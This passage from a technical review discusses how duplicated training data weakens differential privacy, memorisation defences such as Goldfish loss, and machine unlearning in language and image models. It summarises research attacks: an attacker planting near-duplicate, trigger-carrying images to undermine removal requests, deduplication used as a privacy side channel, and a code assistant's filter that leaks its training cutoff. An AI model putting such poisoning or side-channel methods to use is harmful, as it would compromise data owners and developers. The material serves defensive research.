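and the same holds with the two training sets exchanged. Suppose someone inspects the model to judge whether the example was in the data. Nothing they find can change the odds by a factor of more than *e*^ε. With ε = 1, this factor is 2.7, so a person who starts with even odds can become at most 73% certain.

The usual method for differentially private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. Because the limit applies to each copy separately, ten copies can change the parameters up to ten times as much as one, while the noise stays the same.

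The guarantee weakens in the same way. Removing each copy can change the probability by a factor of up to *e*^ε, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to *e*^(10ε).

| Copies, with ε = 1 for each | ε for all copies together | Largest change in the odds | Greatest certainty, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
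| 10 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower. But a guarantee that allows near certainty is of little use. Most practical versions also add a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, and this grows as well. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten copies, it becomes

δ × (1 + *e* + *e*² + … + *e*⁹) ≈ 0.13

The calculation also applies when the copies are not identical, so a phone number that appears in ten otherwise different documents has the same weaker protection. A developer could apply the guarantee to all documents about one person as a group, but would first have to find them.

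Differential privacy also slows training and usually makes the model less accurate. Biderman and colleagues note that, for these reasons, developers of large language models rarely use it.

### How deduplication can break the guarantee

Copies weaken differential privacy, so Kandpal and colleagues recommend removing them even when a developer uses differential privacy. However, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that deduplicating first can invalidate the privacy guarantee. The guarantee assumes that adding one example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged, but adding an example can change which others deduplication removes.

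For instance, one photograph may count as a duplicate of 256 others, even though no two of those 256 count as duplicates of each other. The program keeps all 256 if that photograph is missing, but if it is present, the program links them all into one cluster and keeps a single image. Two collections that differ by one photograph can therefore become training sets that differ by hundreds.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 256 near-duplicates of one image. They trained 128 models with differential privacy on deduplicated data. Before deduplication, the data included the original image for some models but not for others. They then ran a membership test and used its success rate to calculate the lowest ε that could explain the results.

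| ε according to the standard analysis | Actual ε, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

In the first case, the supposed limit on the change in the odds was 2.7, but the true limit was at least 1,800. The training method worked correctly, and its guarantee still applied to the deduplicated dataset, but not to the data as collected, which is what matters to the people who provided it.

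The attack requires someone to add data to the collection, and it works best if they know how the developer removes duplicates. Ordinary duplicates on the web are unlikely to have such a large effect. But differential privacy is supposed to hold for any dataset, including one that an attacker has tampered with. To make a valid claim of differential privacy, a developer would have to calculate the guarantee for deduplication and training together.

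### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Another approach keeps the copies but prevents the model from learning them completely. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced Goldfish loss, a version of which the developers of Apertus later used. It ignores about one token in every *k*:

*L* = −(1/|*G*|) Σ *G*ᵢ ln P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

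Here *G*ᵢ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that are not ignored. The model still receives the ignored tokens as context, but has to guess them when it reproduces the passage.

A model that has to guess some of the tokens in a long passage will rarely reproduce it exactly, even if its guesses are fairly good. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that gives each token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999 has a 77% chance of reciting 256 tokens without an error. If it has to guess every third token, with a 0.95 probability of being right each time, the chance falls to 1%. For a 16-token passage the chance falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method does little to protect a short text such as a phone number.

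If training ignored a different random set of tokens in each copy of a passage, the model would eventually learn the whole passage. To prevent this, training hashes the preceding *h* tokens and ignores the next token whenever the hash falls below 1/*k*.

Hans and colleagues tested Goldfish loss under extreme conditions by training Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with Goldfish loss at *k* = 4. They also trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With *k* = 3 or 4, the models reproduced these passages barely better than a model that had never seen them.

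Scores on standard benchmarks did not consistently fall, but training takes longer. With *k* = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion of them.

Goldfish loss can also work when it ignores far fewer tokens, as Xu and colleagues found when they repeated their experiment with Gutenberg books using a version that ignored 2%. After training on 128 copies, the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 in Rouge-L on most extracts, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Goldfish loss therefore greatly reduced recitation even without the much larger training set used for Apertus.

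Goldfish loss does not hide whether a text was in the training data, because the model still learns from most of the text's tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test based on loss alone identified over 95% of the repeated Wikipedia passages in the ordinary model and under 10% in the goldfish models with *k* = 3 or 4. But a test that also accounted for how compressible each passage was still identified more than 60% in the goldfish models.

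Hans and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is weak against near-copies. The hash determines which tokens the loss ignores, and one changed token alters it for each of the next *h* positions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used *h* = 50 in Apertus, and the Gutenberg books they inserted had a line break about every 21.5 tokens. Nearly every stretch of 50 tokens therefore contained a line break, so a web copy with different line breaks had different hashes almost throughout. About 98% of the tokens ignored in one version would then count towards the loss in the other. This is probably why the model closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 sequences tested, all from famous works.

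Hans and colleagues recommend removing differences in formatting before calculating the hash, which should help with line breaks but not with changed words. A smaller *h* limits the effect of each change, but it can also stop a model from learning common phrases. With *h* = 7, for example, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power".

Some developers instead block copied text when the model generates it. Simple filters also miss near-copies, and they can reveal what was in the training data, since a blocked passage is probably part of it. Debenedetti and colleagues used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to estimate that its developers had last collected training data in October 2021.

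## Removing specific data when copies remain

Deduplication, differential privacy and Goldfish loss all take effect before or during training. Sometimes a developer learns of a problem only afterwards, when a person asks for their data to be removed or a publisher finds that the model reproduces one of the publisher's books. Retraining a large model each time would cost too much, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which change the existing model instead.

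### The retraining standard

An unlearning method works with two sets of data. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data, or a sample that stands in for it. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, give a formal version of the usual standard for success. If *D* is the whole training set, *F* the forget set and *R* everything in *D* except *F*, then

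unlearn(train(*D*), *F*, *R*) ≈ train(*R*)

The unlearned model should behave like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Because training involves random choices, the standard compares the outputs that the two procedures tend to produce, not two individual models.

Most methods try to approach this by training the existing model a little further on a combined loss:

*L* = *L*_forget + α × *L*_retain

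*L*_retain is usually the ordinary loss on the retain set, and α is its weight. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, *L*_forget is the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set, so training makes that text less probable.

A model that has unlearned some examples should do about as well on them as a model retrained without them, which may still classify most of them correctly. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues trained an image classifier on 40,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and randomly chose 5,000 of them as the forget set. The original model classified all 5,000 correctly. A model retrained without them still got 86.3% right, about the same as its 85.9% on test images, because it could recognise a forgotten dog from the other dogs in its training data. An unlearning method that pushes accuracy on the forget set far below 86% has overcorrected, and the unusual errors could reveal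 which images it removed.

Copies in the retain set, the data not marked for removal, count as legitimate training data. Suppose someone asks a developer to remove one of the 61,036 copies of a sentence about weddings in C4. A model trained without that copy would be almost the same as the original, so a removal method that changed nothing would pass a comparison with it. If enough copies remain, even perfect retraining teaches the model the content again.

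The exact duplicate equivalent ρ, which expresses a fuzzy duplicate's effect on a membership test as a fraction of an exact copy's, gives a rough idea of how much would remain. Suppose a passage has 10 exact copies and 30 fuzzy duplicates with a ρ of 0.6. If the effects simply added up, these would count as

10 + 30 × 0.6 = 28 exact copies

Deleting the exact copies would leave 18, or nearly two-thirds of the total. The remaining share could be larger for heavily repeated web text. Sequences with 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama had about 3,000 fuzzy duplicates within 10 token edits, and real near-copies at that distance had a ρ of about 0.71. By the same calculation, deleting all 1,000 exact copies would remove less than a third of the total. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up at such numbers, but Liu and colleagues' models could still complete many deleted sequences after retraining.

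*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could use duplicates to falsely accuse a developer of ignoring a removal request. The attacker copies some images from a classifier's training set, gets the copies into the same set and later asks the developer to remove them. To check the removal, the researchers put a trigger in both the originals and the copies, a pattern that made the classifier assign them to a chosen wrong class. After they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch without the attacker's copies, the trigger still worked on 99.6% of those copies because the originals were still in the training data.

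Retraining did what the definition requires, although Ye and colleagues call this a failure of retraining. The problem was that the forget set contained only one of the two sets of copies. The same thing would happen without an attacker if someone asked a developer to remove a photograph that it had also collected from another website.

Deduplication before training would catch identical copies. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained a network to make near-duplicates by minimising

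|*E*(copy) − *E*(original)| − λ × |copy − original|

where *E* gives the features that an existing classifier extracts from an image, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting images have similar features but very different pixels, and some of them evaded deduplication. They were designed to do so, however, and they do not tell us how often ordinary near-copies would.

### Three kinds of request

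In the European Union, people can request erasure of their personal data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation must erase someone's data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data for their original purpose, or the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal ground for using the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who process the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

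The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers someone's personal data wherever an organisation holds them. The article does not mention trained models, but Ye and colleagues interpret the law as also requiring developers to remove the data's influence on a model.

Requests to developers can have at least three different aims, and remaining copies affect each one differently.

| Request | Successful if | Effect of remaining copies |
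|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | The dataset no longer contains the record, and the model behaves as if retrained without it | The model can meet the standard and still output the content |
| Stop reproducing a work | The model no longer outputs the work's wording | Exact and fuzzy duplicates, including quotations in unrelated documents, help the model recite it |
| Forget a fact | The model can't state or use the fact, however the user asks | Paraphrases and translations also teach the fact, as do other facts from which it follows |

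Paraphrases matter least when the request is for a model to stop reproducing a work, because they add much less than exact copies to memorisation of the original wording. They may matter more than exact copies when the request is to forget a fact, as the name-only tests of Hubble's 8B model suggest.

### Finding the text of a song or book

Most unlearning experiments start with a ready-made forget set. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the lyrics, but does not know which training documents contain them. Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test how well a developer could put together a forget set from such a request. It uses the same 4,616 songs and 50 books that they searched for in training data.

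Parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents, which was not unusual. In the same collection, the researchers found runs of at least five words from 98.6% of the works, and the median work had matches in 119 documents. Some of these matches must be common phrases unrelated to the work, but the search also missed any copy with different punctuation or spacing.

For each of six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Jha and colleagues chose up to 50 works that the model could partly recite. They gave the model 100 characters of a work at a time and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least 0.1%. They then built forget sets in three ways:

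- Keyword search, which ranks stretches of training documents by the words they share with the work.
- Exact search, which finds the longest strings of the work that occur in the training documents.
- Direct selection, which takes every passage from the work itself, including all those used in the test.

The first experiments used these forget sets with SimNPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the continuations in the forget set. Unlearning the sets found by keyword search reduced the number of extractable passages from the requested works by about 21% on average, and unlearning those found by exact search reduced it by 22%. The number from other works, which the models were supposed to keep, fell at least as much, by 23% to 26%.

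Direct selection removed 99.4% of the extractable passages requested for removal, but also 86.3% of those from other works. Scores on six general tests fell by 5.5 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning problems and could no longer recite any of the other works.

The weak results of the two searches were partly due to SimNPO. Jha and colleagues tested two other methods on three of the models, using the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions, but with a lower score for the correct tokens in the forget set. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. Each cell of the table shows the reduction in extractable passages from the requested works, then the reduction for other works.

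| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Keyword search, later training data | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact search, later training data | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Direct selection | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the requested passages even when the search was incomplete. It made two passes over the forget set while SimNPO made only one, so the comparison does not show that UNDIAL is better in general. No combination suppressed the requested works without also suppressing others. With direct selection, however, UNDIAL left the average score on the general tests almost unchanged.

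Other works may have been damaged because the retain set consisted of Wikipedia text, so nothing in training encouraged the models to preserve other lyrics. The searches also covered only data from the Olmo project, including about 11% of its pretraining text, while four of the six models came from other developers and had different training data. This can't fully explain the weak results with SimNPO, because the two searches reduced the requested passages by 43% to 45% in the larger Olmo model but by less than 2% in the smaller one.

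A company might be happy for its model to stop reciting songs altogether, so Jha and colleagues also tested whether the models still knew what the works were about, with questions such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. After SimNPO with direct selection, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on average. Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 points, well over half of its original 34.7%.

Some lyrics can be extracted from a model even if its training data contain no copy of the song. The Weeknd's "Drive" came out after the developers of two of the models had collected their training data, but both models gave a high probability to parts of the chorus that nearly repeat the prompt. A model retrained with every known copy removed would still complete these lines. To prevent this, a developer would have to block the output or accept a model that is worse at continuing repetitive text.

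### Removing one text and keeping its neighbours

The Hubble models make it possible to test unlearning without searching for copies. Wei and colleagues used the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, and chose the passages from little-read books and the invented biographies that each appeared 256 times in its training data. They put half of these texts in the forget set and tried to preserve the other half. An unlearning method changes the model, not the dataset, so one example can represent all 256 identical copies.

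Ideally, the model would perform on the forgotten texts like the Hubble model trained without insertions, and its performance on everything else would stay the same. Wei and colleagues tried RMU and two other methods, each with many settings, and none came close enough to this goal. All of them weakened the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep, and performance also fell on similar texts it had not been trained on.

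The retain set was Wikipedia text in one set of runs, as in Jha and colleagues' experiments, and in another it was the texts that the model was supposed to keep. The overall pattern was the same in both, though two of the three methods did worse with the second retain set. A better retain set might therefore not have prevented the damage to other songs in CleanSlate. Every text had 256 copies, so the experiment can't show whether a text with four copies would be easier to remove.

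Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues try to prevent this kind of damage by choosing more carefully which parameters to change. They estimate the importance of a parameter θ for a set of images as

*s* = |θ × *g*|

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on those images with respect to θ. An existing method finds the units with the most important parameters for the forget set, resets up to 30% of all parameters and trains these again on the retain set. The new versions also take importance for the retain set into account. The simplest one replaces *s* with

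max(*s*_forget − *s*_retain, 0)

so that it leaves alone any parameter that matters more for the retained images.

To measure the damage, the researchers found the most similar retained image of the same class for each forgotten image, which gave 4,575 different images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy was below the retrained model's. A negative number means accuracy was higher, so the method had not removed enough.

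| How parameters are chosen | Forgotten images | Similar retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Importance for the forget set only | 2.70 | 0.31 |
| Difference, using 5,000 retained images | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Difference, using all retained images | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Six weighted differences | 1.42 to 2.90 | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Two ratios | −3.86 and −3.74 | 0.02 and 0.00 |

The simple difference did best, but the evidence is weak. An accuracy gap of 0.31 points is about 14 of the 4,575 images, and 0.04 points is about two. According to the paper's abstract, the approach "consistently reduces collateral damage", but four of the six weighted versions harmed similar images more than the existing method did. The existing method also harmed similar images less than retained images in general, for which the gap was 0.49 points. This does not fit the idea that the most similar images are harmed most.

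Protecting similar images can also defeat the purpose of a removal request if some of them are copies. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of near-duplicates, so a random forget set probably leaves near-copies of many of its images in the retain set. Preserving the model's performance on those near-copies is correct under the retraining standard, but it preserves the content that someone wanted removed. A developer has to decide which neighbours are copies to remove and which are independent examples to keep. A similarity score alone isn't enough to decide this, since unrelated images made from the same template can score highly too.

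### Forgetting a fact

Facts that occur often in training are harder to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small language models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on biographies of 10,000 invented people. A sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The extra copies repeated the same details, but many were reworded because a program chose the sentence template at random each time. By the end of training, the models answered questions about both groups with similar accuracy.

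The researchers then tried to remove one detail at a time, such as the employer, by unlearning questions and answers about it. Gradient ascent lowered the smallest model's score on these questions to well below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and let it continue to the employer, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent people.

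The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but retained more of the biographies. Training a model to reply "I don't know" barely affected its biography scores, which were above 98% for both groups. A developer who tested only the question format used for unlearning would wrongly conclude that the detail was gone.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, using facts about capitals, book authors and other subjects. They counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, and compared groups whose typical counts differed at least a hundredfold. The rarer facts were easier to remove. After unlearning, the model could often still answer reworded questions about the frequent facts. When it could not, it still judged the correct answer to be true with a score above 99%.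 Well-known capitals may also be harder to remove because they are connected to so many other facts. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem.

A developer may be able to remove a fact from a model without the exact wording of its sources. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite two forget sets, one covering hazardous biological knowledge and the other consisting of the Harry Potter books. They then compared unlearning from the rewritten text with unlearning from the original. The table shows scores on questions about each subject and on knowledge the model should keep.

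| Forget set | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Harry Potter | Other knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original text | 32.3% | 56.9% | 1.2 | 57.2 |
| Rewritten text | 31.4% | 56.8% | 0.0 | 50.7 |

Unlearning with rewritten text removed knowledge about as well as unlearning with the original, although for the books it also removed another 6.5 points of knowledge that should have stayed. Masking 30% of the tokens in the forget set also made little difference. The researchers attribute this to key terms, since the rewritten biology text kept 94.5% of the terms that a language model had labelled essential. Unlearning evidently spreads from one wording to others, which helps when the developer has not found every copy. For the same reason, it probably also spreads to related text that should stay.

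None of this makes the model equivalent to a retrained one. The Harry Potter benchmark measures how well a membership test can still identify the forgotten text, with an ideal score of zero. The score was −57.5 before unlearning, −42.1 after unlearning from the original and −53.4 after unlearning from the rewritten version. Unlearning from the rewritten version therefore hardly changed the score, although the paper describes the result as strong suppression of privacy leakage. In the biology experiment, unlearned models continued a passage from the forget set with line breaks and stray symbols. A retrained model would have written an ordinary continuation, perhaps with the wrong facts.

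Forgotten facts can also return when a developer trains the model further. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets and tested whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names. One set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

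With all three unlearning methods tested, the questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors, which is surprising because the latter contained those names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none. The model could not have learned the names from text about other people, so it must still have stored them, whereas a retrained model would have had none to recover.

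This matters for records that follow a template, such as directory entries or the biographies in Hubble. Further training on other people's entries could bring back a deleted one, even if no copy of it remains in the data. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made such recovery less likely and reduced the damage to general performance. Near-copies of the deleted entry would probably restore it even more easily, so a developer who plans to keep training an unlearned model also needs to remove them from the dataset.
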